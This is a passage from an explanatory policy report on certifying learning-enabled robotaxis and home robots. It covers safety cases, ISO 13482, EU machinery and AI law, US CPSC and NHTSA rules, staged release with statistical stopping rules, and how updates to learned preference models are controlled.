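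The proposal has practical advantages. A manufacturer may release several versions a year, and an authority that had to examine each one would either delay safety improvements or approve them with little scrutiny. An audit can also find causes of failure that a driving test misses. An auditor can ask who wrote the raters' instructions, whether anyone checked what the raters had noticed, and who may release a planner after a failed test.

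However, a company can follow good procedures and still produce a bad preference model. The robotaxi's manufacturer could document its clips, train its raters, test the model on unseen comparisons and have the right managers approve the release, even if every rater overlooked the phone. The audit would catch this only if the procedures required checking the raters' attention. The proposal also fits poorly with the forum's 2024 recommendation on significant changes to certified functions, because retuning the model on new ratings can be such a change.

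The better arrangement would combine the audit with a short set of behavioural tests for every version. The authority would examine the company's procedures periodically, and would run or supervise tests of each new planner on the same kinds of paired scenes. Approving an update would then take days instead of months, and a changed preference would have to show up in the planner's behaviour during testing before passengers and pedestrians encountered it.

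### When a safety case becomes advocacy

The most serious objection to safety cases is that the manufacturer writes them to obtain approval. Nancy Leveson, whose group developed STPA, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away contrary evidence. She argues that engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

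The standard example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. The manufacturer completed it for the fleet shortly before a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had missed the key dangers, and that people widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway after decades of service, which had undermined the work.

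A preference model gives the manufacturer even more room to argue for its own product. The company chooses the raters, the clips, the question, the reference driver and the pass mark. These choices can each be reasonable and still all favour the planner it has already built.

Defenders of safety cases first point to independent assessment, which helps only if the assessor is competent and willing to disagree. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, but Haddon-Cave found that it had failed to do its job properly. The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) warns that AI skills are concentrated in the private sector, which makes it hard for authorities to build their own. An authority may then rely on experts who also work for manufacturers or hope to.

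An assessor can partly compensate by running new tests as well as reading the manufacturer's. The International Transport Forum points out that manufacturers can overfit, tuning a car to pass known scenarios without making it safer in others, and recommends updating and randomising the scenarios. The number of new scenes also matters, because a planner that chooses wrongly in 5% of scenes with a distracted pedestrian has a 36% chance of getting through 20 new scenes without an error, but only about a 5% chance of getting through 60.

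Listing defeaters is a more direct reply to Leveson, because it obliges the manufacturer to write down how its argument could fail. But the manufacturer also writes the list, and may include only the doubts it can answer. The list could also miss doubts that nobody in the company has thought of, such as "the raters did not notice the phone" in the robotaxi's case. The assessor and people outside the company, such as pedestrian groups and crash researchers, should therefore be able to add doubts. Each doubt should stay marked as open until somebody has evidence against it.

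The UN approach includes periodic internal and external audits. These can show whether the company followed its procedures, reported its failed tests and acted on warnings from staff. They are less useful for deciding whether a two-second wait is safe, for the same reason that audits of AI management are less useful for that purpose.

Fixed pass/fail tests would leave the manufacturer less room to argue, and authorities should use them for behaviour that a rule can define, such as stopping at a red light. They are a poor replacement for the whole safety case, because no practical set of tests can cover every situation in which a learned preference matters, and a manufacturer could train the vehicle on the tests.

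On balance, the replies answer the objection only where someone other than the manufacturer can withhold approval and has the skill to test the car. The UN regulations give authorities that power, but their skill will vary. The SELF DRIVE text provides neither before release, so the objection applies most strongly to it. An authority with limited staff could start with the doubt that is easiest to test and most damaging if true. For the robotaxi, that means showing the raters the same clips again with the phone highlighted.

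## Getting a home robot certified

No American authority has to approve an ordinary home robot before it goes on sale, and EU law requires an outside assessment only for certain machines. The manufacturer chooses the standards that fit its product, tests the robot against them, and then either declares that the robot complies or pays a certifier to check. Retailers and insurers may insist on a certificate even where the law doesn't. The certifier normally sees the robot before its owner has used it, and so cannot examine the preference for fast deliveries that the robot learns later.

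### Choosing a standard

ISO 13482 fits the home robot best. Its first edition, from 2014, covers personal care robots and is still current. The second edition was a final draft in the approval phase by mid-June 2026, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, and does not appear to have been published since. An earlier public draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), widens the scope to service robots in homes and businesses. It drops the clauses on robots that carry people and adds clauses on cybersecurity and the use of lifts. It excludes toys, medical devices, cleaning robots and anything faster than 20 km/h, but covers a robot that fetches drinks.

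A second candidate, IEC 63682, comes from the committee that writes safety standards for household appliances. VDE's *Robots for household and similar use* (2026) describes a draft for robots used indoors, which was open for comment until 15 July 2026. The draft deals with foreseeable hazards to "all persons", which should include a visiting toddler. The original proposal, BSI's *Household and similar electrical appliances*, was meant for manual appliances that manufacturers are making autonomous, and it excluded robots under ISO 13482. If the final standard keeps that exclusion, the home robot will stay under ISO 13482. An appliance made autonomous, such as a kettle that can move around the home, would come under both the IEC standard and the existing standard for kettles.

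In North America the manufacturer could use UL 3300, published in May 2024. It requires that a robot not endanger people or its surroundings in normal use or foreseeable misuse, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *How Standards are Making Robots Safe for Public and Commercial Spaces*. The standard excludes robots intended to treat, steady or move people, including at home, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (2024). The home robot would probably qualify while it only carries tea, but the manufacturer would need another standard if it also advertised that the robot helps people get out of a chair. UL Solutions offers certification to both UL 3300 and ISO 13482, according to its *Consumer and Commercial Robots*.

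ISO 25785-1, a draft standard for robots that balance themselves, does not cover two-legged home robots. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* limits the standard to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, and a note refers makers of household robots to other standards such as ISO 13482. Work on the draft began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, so even factories will probably not have the finished standard until 2028.

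The industrial limit leaves a gap. Cutting the power makes a wheeled robot stop, but it can make a two-legged one fall over while carrying the tea. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather calls stability the main safety concern for humanoids and finds that no current standard fully addresses it. In Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*, the roboticist Melonee Wise points out that keeping a safe distance, the usual protection for mobile robots, works badly for a machine built to touch things.

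### Taking the robot through ISO 13482

The 2024 draft would take the home robot through roughly five steps:

1. **Intended use.** The manufacturer describes the robot's tasks and the people who may be near it. The preference model plays no part yet.
2. **Hazards.** The manufacturer goes through a list of significant hazards, from batteries to collisions, and assesses the risks. The preference model comes in here, under a clause on "autonomous decisions and actions", since hurrying past a toddler is such a decision.
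3. **Protection.** Safer design comes first, then safeguards, then information for the user. For hot tea, these could be a mug with a lid, a safety filter that limits speed near people, and a warning in the manual.
4. **Reliability of the safeguards.** The more severe, likely and unavoidable an injury is, the more reliable the safeguard has to be. This step covers the safety filter and leaves out the preference model.
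5. **Verification.** Testers measure quantities such as braking distance. They would be testing the robot with its factory preferences.

The clause on autonomous decisions, including its part on verification, takes up less than two pages of a draft more than 120 pages long. The 2014 edition has a similar clause, which requires that wrong decisions not cause an unacceptable risk. Under both clauses, the manufacturer has to work out which decisions are wrong. A manufacturer that sees the robot's purpose as delivering hot tea promptly could test a thousand fast deliveries to an owner who lives alone and record no wrong decisions.

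The fourth step shows how much more closely the standard controls faults. If the risk assessment calls for performance level d, a common requirement for machine safety functions, the function that limits the robot's speed must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A fleet of 10,000 robots switched on all year runs for 87.6 million hours, so the limit allows at most about 88 dangerous failures. In the earlier example of a fleet that size, the 50 robots that had learned to hurry past toddlers would make about 1,100 dangerous deliveries a year. None of these deliveries counts as a failure, because the speed limiter worked as designed.

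A certifier can find better test conditions in the research literature. Tsai and colleagues list five changes that a robot carrying a hot drink past a person or a dog should handle without spilling it:

- A chair moves into its path.
- A new task arrives while it is holding the drink.
- Somebody commands an unsafe speed.
- Its software fails to detect a person.
- The floor is more slippery than expected.

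For the third condition, the safe response is to limit the speed or refuse the command. The robot should respond the same way to a learned preference for speed, but this is harder to notice because no command arrives. The certifier would have to add it as a sixth condition and let the robot learn from an impatient owner before the test.

### The dispute over tests for people and robots together

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, argues in *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (IEEE Spectrum, 2026) that the revision of ISO 13482 is too limited. He accepts that the standard covers hazard identification and risk assessment, and that related guidance recognises incorrect autonomous decisions as a hazard. But he finds no binding criteria, test methods or enforcement for hazards that arise from how a person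 and a robot affect each other.

A personalised robot makes such effects worse. Suppose a home robot first passes its owner one metre away, the owner politely steps aside, and the robot infers that it may pass 10% closer next time. If this repeats at each pass, after seven passes the robot leaves only 0.9^7 metres, or about 48 centimetres. The owner now steps aside more quickly, which the robot treats as further evidence that it may pass closer. A tester who measured one pass on the first day would have recorded a metre. A fixed minimum of 80 centimetres would have stopped the drift at the third reduction.

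Lee also asks whose behaviour counts as normal. A frail person may not be able to step aside, and he notes that older adults, often the intended users of care robots, are not systematically represented in the groups that write the standard. He considers restricting the operating domain a poor solution because homes ordinarily contain children, visitors, pets and clutter.

Standards writers have a reasonable case for leaving some of this open. The introduction to ISO's 2024 draft explains that risks vary with the type of robot, its purpose and how people install and operate it, so the manufacturer has to assess its own application. A footnote requires anyone who uses the figures in certain older standards, such as how fast people approach a machine, to consider whether those figures suit elderly people and children. According to Novanta, a company helping to develop ISO 25785-1, that standard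 similarly aims to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them, so that it doesn't hold back new control methods.

That is a good argument against prescribing a particular kind of preference model, but a weak one against Lee, because a minimum clearance after a month of learning and a maximum rate of spills near children are both outcomes. Lee's complaint that the standard lacks enforcement is less convincing, since enforcement is the job of governments and courts. The larger obstacle may be a shortage of research to base the limits on. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviews 121 studies of humanoid safety, most of which concern physical safety. Fewer deal with standards or with social and ethical questions.

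### The EU's Machinery Regulation

European law will cover learning machines in more detail from 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation replaces a directive from 2006 (Pilz, 2023). The manufacturer first has to establish whether the regulation covers its robot. The regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them instead (iTeh Standards). A robot vacuum cleaner is clearly such an appliance, but a robot that fetches, tidies and carries is harder to classify. If it counts as an appliance with a radio link, the manufacturer may assess its safety without an outside body.

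If the regulation applies, Article 25 determines who checks the robot. Most manufacturers may assess their own machines. A third party must take part in the assessment for six categories in Part A of Annex I, even if the manufacturer follows a European standard. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists these categories. The third party can examine the design, audit the company's full quality system or inspect each unit.

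Two of the six categories concern machine learning. One covers separately sold safety components that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and ensure safety functions. The other covers machines with such systems built in, and the third party has to assess only those systems. A safety function reduces a risk, and its failure would increase that risk. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025) points out that the term could cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or also models that changed during training and then stayed fixed.

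| Design of the home robot | Must a third party assess it? |
|---|---|
| The preference model learns from the owner; the safety filter uses fixed rules and simple distance sensors | No |
| The same, but the filter uses a frozen learned model to detect people | Unclear |
| The filter's person detector keeps learning in the home | Yes, for the filter and detector |
| The learned preferences determine the safe speed near people | Yes, for the system that sets the speed |

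The first design is the safest of the four and gets the least outside scrutiny. Less scrutiny is defensible for collisions, because the filter limits what a wrong preference can do. It is much less satisfactory for tablets left on a low table, which a distance sensor cannot prevent. A manufacturer could keep its preference model out of third-party assessment by calling it a convenience feature, so an authority should look at what harm the model can cause and give little weight to the label.

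Some general requirements in Annex III of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) apply no matter who assesses the machine. The risk assessment must cover foreseeable hazards from the way a self-evolving machine is intended to develop after sale. The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions. Neither the machine nor its operator may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning.

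That last rule comes closer than anything else in these texts to addressing the home robot's problem. It would forbid the robot from learning to come closer than a minimum distance. It might also cover a learned habit of moving at the full permitted speed, but this is debatable because the habit doesn't change the speed limit. The manufacturer should assume that the rule covers it and assess the robot operating at its limits.

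The General Product Safety Regulation, a consumer law that has applied since December 2024, fills part of the gap for products and risks that no more specific EU safety law covers. It lists a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" among the things to consider when judging whether the product is safe. It also mentions vulnerable consumers, such as children and older people, but sets no test for either consideration.

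### How the AI Act fits in

The EU's AI Act sets stricter requirements for high-risk systems, including data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. AI in a product counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component or the product itself, and the law covering that product requires a third party to assess it. A home robot's preference model would usually meet neither condition.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The high-risk duties for AI built into products now start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the date for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education. The omnibus also narrows the definition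 of a safety component, according to European Parliament records.

SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the Machinery Regulation moved from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's first annex, where only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly. The European Commission must add the relevant requirements to machinery law in time for them to apply from 2 August 2028. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* states that these requirements will cover AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

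A home robot sold as machinery in February 2027 will therefore have to meet only the Machinery Regulation for about 18 months. The later requirements may not cover its preference model either, because they also depend on whether the AI performs a safety function. The Commission could reduce the problem by clarifying that a learned component performs a safety function if it determines how fast a robot moves near people or where it leaves dangerous objects.

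### The United States

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) acts mostly after a product is on sale. It has no general power to approve consumer products in advance, although children's products need third-party testing against any rule that covers them. The law directs it to rely on voluntary standards where they reduce the risk enough and most manufacturers follow them. CPSC staff can help shape those standards. For example, *CPSC Staff Meeting Log* (Dayal, 2021) records that two CPSC employees attended a meeting about which robots UL 3300 should cover.

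Once the robot is in homes, the manufacturer must tell the CPSC within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the robot has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The commission can then negotiate a recall or, after a hearing, order one. Under its rules, a product that matches its design exactly can still be defective if the design presents a risk of injury. A robot can therefore be defective even if its preference model accurately reproduces its owner's habits.

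Dangerous habits that a robot has learned are hard to detect. A parent who sees a robot spill tea on a child may blame the mug, the floor or the child, and a report of a single scald does not show that the robot had learned to hurry. The manufacturer can't tell which other robots have the same habit unless it can inspect what each has learned, so it may have to correct all 10,000 to be sure of reaching the 50 that have it. The duty to report also discourages companies from collecting data on near misses, because a company without that data has less to report. A voluntary standard that required companies to collect it would help the CPSC more than another battery test.

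### Robots on the market and the staff behind them

Most home robots on sale still do one job, such as vacuuming or mowing. Consumer robot sales rose 37% in 2025, according to an International Federation of Robotics release carried by LiveNews.co.nz, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). About 7,000 full-size humanoids were sold that year for commercial and professional work, and many humanoid applications still needed a remote human operator. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) cites a projection of about 82,000 humanoids for 2026 but describes those meant to tidy homes as prototypes.

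Companies have nevertheless begun to sell them. 1X, a Norwegian-founded company based in California, started taking orders for its $20,000 NEO humanoid in October 2025. It said owners could schedule sessions in which its staff would operate the robot remotely to do chores it had not yet learned, and that the robot would learn from these sessions.

Remote operation complicates certification. The robot may learn the preferences of an employee wearing a headset, who cannot feel the heat of the mug and may be under pressure to finish the chore. The safety record can also mislead. If a trial covers 10,000 deliveries without a spill, but staff took over for all 100 that had a toddler in the room, the trial provides no evidence about how the robot behaves near toddlers by itself. UL 3300's scope mentions commercial robots that can keep operating without a trained person stepping in, so it is a rather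 poor fit for a robot that depends on remote staff.

Good records would also help establish what caused an incident. In *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it*, Ulanoff (2026) reacts to a video of a humanoid accidentally kicking a child in the chest and wants such robots kept away from children until they are safe. A video like this shows that the robot can hurt someone, but not whether the cause was poor balance, a missed detection, a remote operator or a learned habit.

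In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the American humanoid robot maker Figure, sued the company, alleging that it fired him after he warned executives that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure said it fired him for poor performance. Although the allegation is about the robots' force rather than preferences, it is a reason for certifiers to speak privately with a manufacturer's safety engineers as well as read the file the company submits.

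Companion robots raise a different worry because they are designed to please. Calo's *House Robots Are Coming* describes the Familiar, a furry, dog-sized robot from one of the creators of the Roomba. It bonds with members of the household and logs information about them. *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (China Daily, 2026) reports that regulators and industry experts in China have called for clear ethical boundaries for robots that offer emotional companionship. A companion robot that learns to keep its owner's attention could do harm without moving, and that harm would be hard to measure under a standard built mainly around physical hazards.

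### What a certifier could ask for

A certifier can test the range that a robot's future preferences may reach, but not the preferences themselves. Suppose the home robot's learning can adjust only three settings: carrying speed, distance from people and the height at which it puts things down. Each has a fixed minimum and maximum, so there are 2^3 = 8 combinations of extremes. Repeating the test plan's 60 deliveries past a child-sized dummy for each combination would take 480 runs. Ten adjustable settings would have 1,024 combinations and need 61,440 runs.

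Manufacturers who want a certificate therefore have a reason to let the robot learn a few bounded settings. A robot that stores preferences as sentences, such as "likes tea hot", has no such settings unless a separate component turns each sentence into permitted values. Testing the extremes is enough only if the danger is greatest there. A medium speed could be worse if it makes the tea slosh in time with the robot's steps, so the certifier should also test some combinations of middle values.

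The table lists evidence that a certifier could request for the hot-drinks task. "Required" means required by the current edition of ISO 13482 or, where the entry mentions EU law, by the EU Machinery Regulation from January 2027. Semantic safety tests could supplement this evidence, but neither the standard nor the regulation requires them.

| Evidence | Required now? |
|---|---|
| A risk assessment that includes everyone the robot may foreseeably meet, such as a visiting toddler | Yes |
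| Limits on speed and force near people, with proof that the safeguards are reliable enough | Yes |
| Stopping tests with a full mug on ordinary household floors | Partly: stopping tests, but a full mug only if the risk assessment leads to one |
| A list of every decision that the preference model influences, with the worst result of a wrong estimate | Partly: wrong decisions must not cause unacceptable risk, but no list is necessary |
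| The source of the preference data, including demonstrations by remote staff, and the assumptions behind it | No |
| The range of each learned setting, with tests at the extremes | Partly: EU law forbids learned changes to safety settings that could create a hazard |
| Paired deliveries with and without a toddler, after the robot has learned from an owner living alone | No |
| Results from copies trained in several hundred simulated households | No |
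| Trials lasting several weeks with older people, measuring how speed and clearance change | No |
| A dated log of what the robot has learned | Partly: EU law requires logs for safety software, but not for other preferences |
| Separate safety records for autonomous and remotely operated deliveries | No |
| Instructions that let the owner see, correct and delete learned preferences | Partly: a user manual, but not access to the preferences |

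The list of decisions is the best place to start, because it takes little work and determines what else the certifier needs to test. Guidance from the University of York on safety cases for autonomous systems already treats analysing a system's decisions as a separate activity that comes before the search for hazardous scenarios. If the manufacturer can't produce the list, the certifier should certify the robot only with personalisation switched off.

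## Releasing in stages and controlling updates

Approval or a certificate lets a manufacturer start selling robots, but some errors will appear only in use. A planner that passes 300 test scenes without a mistake could still be wrong 1% of the time. The manufacturer can limit the harm by starting with a few robots in easy conditions and widening their use as evidence accumulates. It should write down the requirements for each stage in advance, because a company that has promised customers a launch date will be tempted to explain away bad results.

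### Four stages

The table shows a possible plan for the robotaxi, with illustrative figures.

| Stage | Condition to enter | Condition to move on | Condition to halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Silent running:** a person drives, and the planner only records what it would have done | The planner has passed its tests before release | Reviewers have checked 20,000 encounters with distracted pedestrians and found no choice likely to injure someone | The planner would probably have hit someone |
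| **Supervised use:** the planner drives, and a trained driver can take over | Every problem from silent running has a tested fix; a camera checks that the driver watches the road | 5,000 hours with no more than nine safety-filter interventions | A tenth intervention, or any injury the car helped to cause |
| **Narrow operating domain:** no driver, on a few streets, in dry daylight, at up to 30 km/h | The safety case covers these streets, and staff can stop the whole fleet remotely | Another 5,000 hours within the same limit, with no more near misses per hour than under supervision | As above |
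| **Wider domains:** night, rain and faster roads | New tests cover the added condition | As above, for each addition | As above; the fleet returns to the previous domain |

Silent running can reveal a bad preference before it hurts anyone. Suppose 20 test cars meet 20,000 distracted pedestrians in about a month, and the planner would have moved off sooner than the driver in 400 of those encounters. In three of the 400, the pedestrian then stepped to where the car would have been. At that rate, a full fleet with 60,000 encounters a day would have about nine such cases daily. The recordings can test only single decisions, because once the planner and the driver disagree, the recordings show only what happened after the driver's choice.

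Supervised use tests whole journeys, but its safety depends on the supervisor. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at a phone. The manufacturer should also count the driver's takeovers, because a careful driver may act before the safety filter needs to.

In the last stage, the manufacturer should add one condition at a time. If it adds night driving and rain in the same week and interventions double, it will not know which to withdraw.

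The home robot needs these stages twice, once for the product and once in each household. In a new home, it can deliver tea at its factory speed while a copy of its software with the learned preferences only records the speed it would have chosen. Supervision is harder because an owner who bought a robot to save effort is unlikely to watch it closely, so the manufacturer's staff should supervise the early trials. The first operating domain could be cold drinks in a lidded mug, with hot drinks added later for owners who are alone. The robot would need to detect visitors reliably, or it could end up operating outside that domain whenever somebody arrived.

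### A stopping rule

The limit in the table allows one safety-filter intervention per 1,000 hours. Over 5,000 hours, a planner exactly at the limit would average five. The Poisson distribution gives the chance that it has ten or more anyway:

P(10 or more) = 1 − (sum from k = 0 to 9 of e^(−5) × 5^k / k!) ≈ 0.03

An acceptable planner would therefore be unlikely to need ten interventions, so the manufacturer should halt at the tenth without waiting for the 5,000 hours to end. Halting early does not increase the 3% risk of a false alarm, because the count cannot fall.

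| True interventions per 1,000 hours | Expected in 5,000 hours | Chance of a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3% |
| 2 | 10 | 54% |
| 3 | 15 | 93% |

The rule reliably catches planners that need three times the permitted number of interventions, but it misses nearly half of those that need twice the permitted number. Halting at the eighth intervention would catch 78% of planners at twice the limit, but it would also stop 13% of those exactly at the limit. A longer stage improves both figures. Over 20,000 hours, halting at the 29th intervention would catch about 97% of planners at twice the limit and stop about 3% of those exactly at the limit.

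An extra checkpoint at 1,000 hours can catch a very bad planner sooner. A planner at the limit has only a 2% chance of four or more interventions by then, so the manufacturer could also halt if that many occur. The total risk of a false alarm would still be at most about 5%. After any halt, someone other than the launch manager should decide when to restart.

The calculation assumes that interventions are independent, but ten of them could come from one badly marked roadworks site. The fleet should still halt, because the manufacturer has to investigate to find out whether the interventions share a cause. If the site is the cause, the manufacturer can exclude it from the operating domain and resume elsewhere.

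The count also excludes any harm the filter cannot recognise, such as tablets left on a low table or danger to a pedestrian its detector misses. A robotaxi that waits exactly the minimum two seconds at every crossing never triggers the filter, even if two seconds is too short.

An average intervention rate can hide a dangerous situation even when the filter recognises it. Suppose home robots run for 5,000 hours, with a toddler nearby for 50 of them. Interventions occur at the permitted rate when no toddler is nearby and at 50 times that rate when one is. The expected total is about 7.5 interventions, and the rule halts the trial only 22% of the time. A separate rule that halts the trial at the second intervention near a toddler would stop it 71% of the time. That rule would almost never halt a trial of acceptable robots, which would average 0.05 interventions in those 50 hours.

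The manufacturer therefore also needs limits on other signs, such as how often pedestrians step back or people who are not customers complain. One serious injury should halt the stage regardless of the counts.

### Frozen and adaptive models

Each stage provides evidence about the robot as it was during that stage, so the evidence may not fully apply once the robot has learned more. In Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 1* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield explained that safety certification assumes a system will never change. Learning changes the system's behaviour and invalidates the certificate, which is a good reason aircraft autopilots do not learn. Winfield considered the problem hard but not intractable.

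Manufacturers can use a frozen model, allow a few settings to be personalised within fixed ranges, or let the robot keep learning without such limits.

| | Frozen model | Bounded personalisation | Open-ended learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Retest** | Every decision that a new release makes differently | The extremes and some middle values before sale, and again if a range changes | The learning process before sale, then every new version before it takes control |
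| **Log** | The release running at each event | Each setting, when it changed and the evidence for the change | Every version, its training data and its test results |
| **Reverse** | Return the fleet to the previous release | Reset one setting, or all of them | Restore an earlier version and remove the data that caused the error |
| **Fresh approval** | When a release changes something the approval covers | When the manufacturer adds a setting or widens a range | When the learning process or its limits change |

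An update is easiest to reverse when the model is frozen, because every car runs the same release. A robot that keeps learning after release will repeat a mistake if it is restored to an earlier version and relearns from the same data. Even a single learned preference can be hard to remove. Suppose the home robot inferred "likes things brought fast" from "likes tea hot", and the owner deletes only "likes tea hot". The robot may keep hurrying unless its log links each preference to the evidence behind it.

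Open-ended learning also produces too many versions for anyone to approve individually. If 10,000 robots update themselves every night, they create 3.65 million versions a year. An authority could approve only the learning process, its limits and an automatic test that each version has to pass.

A robot that keeps putting new versions through that test will eventually pass a bad one by luck. Suppose it tests a different version every night on 300 fresh simulated scenes, and each version is wrong in 1% of scenes. There is about a 78% chance that at least one version will pass without an error within 30 nights. The robot should therefore limit its attempts, or keep a running total of errors across versions.

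A frozen model is best for the robotaxi, because passengers gain little from a car that adapts its driving to them, and the adaptation could seriously harm pedestrians. Bounded personalisation suits the home robot's speed, clearance and placement of objects. Open-ended learning is reasonable only for choices such as the order of chores, where a completely wrong preference would merely annoy the owner.

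### When an update needs fresh approval

UN Regulation 156, which took effect in January 2021, sets many of the rules for controlling software updates to road vehicles. Its Spanish text, UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021), requires a manufacturer to hold a certificate for its update management system, valid for up to three years. According to RDW's *Software updates*, the Dutch approval authority can withdraw the certificate sooner.

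*UN Regulation No. 156*, in Glama's English text, requires the manufacturer to check before each update whether the change will affect any approved system, alter the vehicle's functions or make earlier test results inapplicable. The manufacturer must record the update's purpose, the systems affected, whether it sought approval and whether the update passed its tests. It must also tell the approval authority about changes that affect the vehicle's technical performance. The authority can then accept that the vehicle still complies or require another test report.

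Retuning a preference model should usually count as a change that makes old test results inapplicable, even if the update alters no sensor and adds no function. If the robotaxi's new planner waits 1.5 seconds where the old one waited 3, tests of the old planner no longer show how the car behaves at crossings. But the manufacturer is the first to assess the update and could describe it as a comfort improvement. An inspector might not notice, because the regulation requires a new software identification number only when an update leads to a new or extended approval.

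The regulation's rollback rule also covers only updates that fail or stop partway, when the car must be able to restore its previous software or enter a safe state. It does not cover an update that installs correctly but makes the car drive worse. The manufacturer should therefore keep the previous planner ready and decide in advance which results will lead it to restore that planner. The SELF DRIVE text that Bilirakis offered in the US Congress makes rollback procedures and intervention thresholds optional parts of a safety case.

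The regulation is poorly suited to learning that happens inside the car. Its definition of software includes digital data, which would cover a model's learned values. But it defines an update as a "package" and executing one as installing and activating something the vehicle has downloaded. A car that adapts to its owner's takeovers downloads nothing, so a manufacturer could argue that no update has occurred.

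According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the regulation has applied to new EU approvals for cars produced in small series since July 2024, and to existing approvals since July 2026. It does not cover home robots.

A change plan approved in advance could make frequent updates manageable. American law has allowed such plans for medical devices since 2022. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and how they could affect safety. If the Food and Drug Administration authorises the plan, changes that follow it need no new application. A plan for the robotaxi could allow the manufacturer to retune the planner on new ratings if:

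- the hard limits, sensors and operating domain stay the same
- the new planner makes no wrong choice in 300 new pairs of scenes with and without a phone
- it never waits less than the old planner for a distracted pedestrian
- it runs on 5% of the fleet for two weeks before the rest receive it

A planner that broke the third condition would need fresh approval, even if the manufacturer had evidence that the shorter wait was safe. The plan would therefore allow improvements in comfort but keep the most dangerous preference under the authority's control. The Dutch proposal for AI management systems would also avoid repeated approvals, but it would do so by auditing how a company develops its models rather than agreeing in advance how a particular model may change.

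The two-week trial on part of the fleet limits the harm a faulty update can do. Suppose a fleet of 2,000 cars has a total of six near misses a day. An update that doubled the rate would add 84 in two weeks if it went to every car, but about four if it went to 100. An increase that small would be hard to distinguish from chance, so the manufacturer should review each near miss as well as count them.

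### Limits on numbers and conditions of use

Authorities can also control the pace of release. Since 2022 the EU has allowed fully automated vehicles for certain uses under a small-series scheme, with at most 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type a year. The cap limits harm from an unknown error but still allows useful evidence to accumulate. If 1,500 vehicles each run 20 hours a day, they cover about 11 million hours a year. At the EU's indicative criterion of one death per 10 million hours, they would cause about one death a year. A type ten times as dangerous would cause about 11. If the manufacturer registers another 1,500 at the start of the second year, the fleet's total over both years will pass 30 million hours before the second year ends.

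In March 2026 the EU lifted the limit for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself and later returns to its user. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) justifies the change by noting that systems ready for large-scale use already exist and that newer UN rules on steering and braking let these cars meet the normal approval requirements. In exchange, the car may not exceed 30 km/h while parking itself and must avoid every collision with people or obstacles in its path. The tests use an object the size of the smallest road user the car can detect, placed in awkward positions such as behind a curve on a ramp. The manufacturer also needs a process for assessing planned changes to the operating domain.

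Parking was a sensible place to start because a car travelling at 10 km/h that reacts in half a second and brakes hard stops within about two metres, and waiting a little longer for a pedestrian has almost no downside. The manufacturer still specifies the smallest road user that the car can detect, so an authority should check that this includes a crawling child.

The United States controls some releases through exemptions from its vehicle standards. A general exemption lets a manufacturer sell or commercially operate vehicles that do not meet every standard, such as robotaxis without steering wheels. Federal law has long capped most of these exemptions at 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer. Special exemptions cover research and demonstrations but do not let a company charge for rides.

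NHTSA used to set the conditions for an exempted vehicle once, for its whole life. *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes a more flexible approach, which the agency announced in June 2025. A company receives an initial operating authorisation suited to what its system can do at the time, perhaps a slow service in a small area. NHTSA can later widen the authorisation, or change its terms if safety problems arise. The interim guidance explains what information applicants should provide and has a separate section for automated vehicles. The agency asked for comments on it in July 2026.

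This is close to the staged plan above, with an authority deciding when the company may move to the next stage. But it applies only to vehicles that need an exemption. The robotaxi in the running case could avoid it by keeping its steering wheel and pedals. NHTSA has also proposed changing its standards for gear displays, windscreen wipers, tyre labels and brakes to accommodate vehicles without manual controls. As more of these vehicles comply without an exemption, the agency will have fewer chances to attach operating conditions.

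The new standards would not fill that gap. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that the brake proposal keeps the stopping distances but does not address whether a car brakes when it should. NHTSA treats that as a separate question of driving performance and began developing requirements for it in March 2026. In June it withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for automated vehicles.

Exemptions can also be slow. Zoox, which builds robotaxis without manual controls, applied for a general exemption in September 2025, and NHTSA had not decided by late June 2026, according to Covington. A bill in Congress would give the agency one year to decide. A deadline would help companies plan, but NHTSA would need enough staff to examine the evidence in time.

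### Reports, recalls and suspensions

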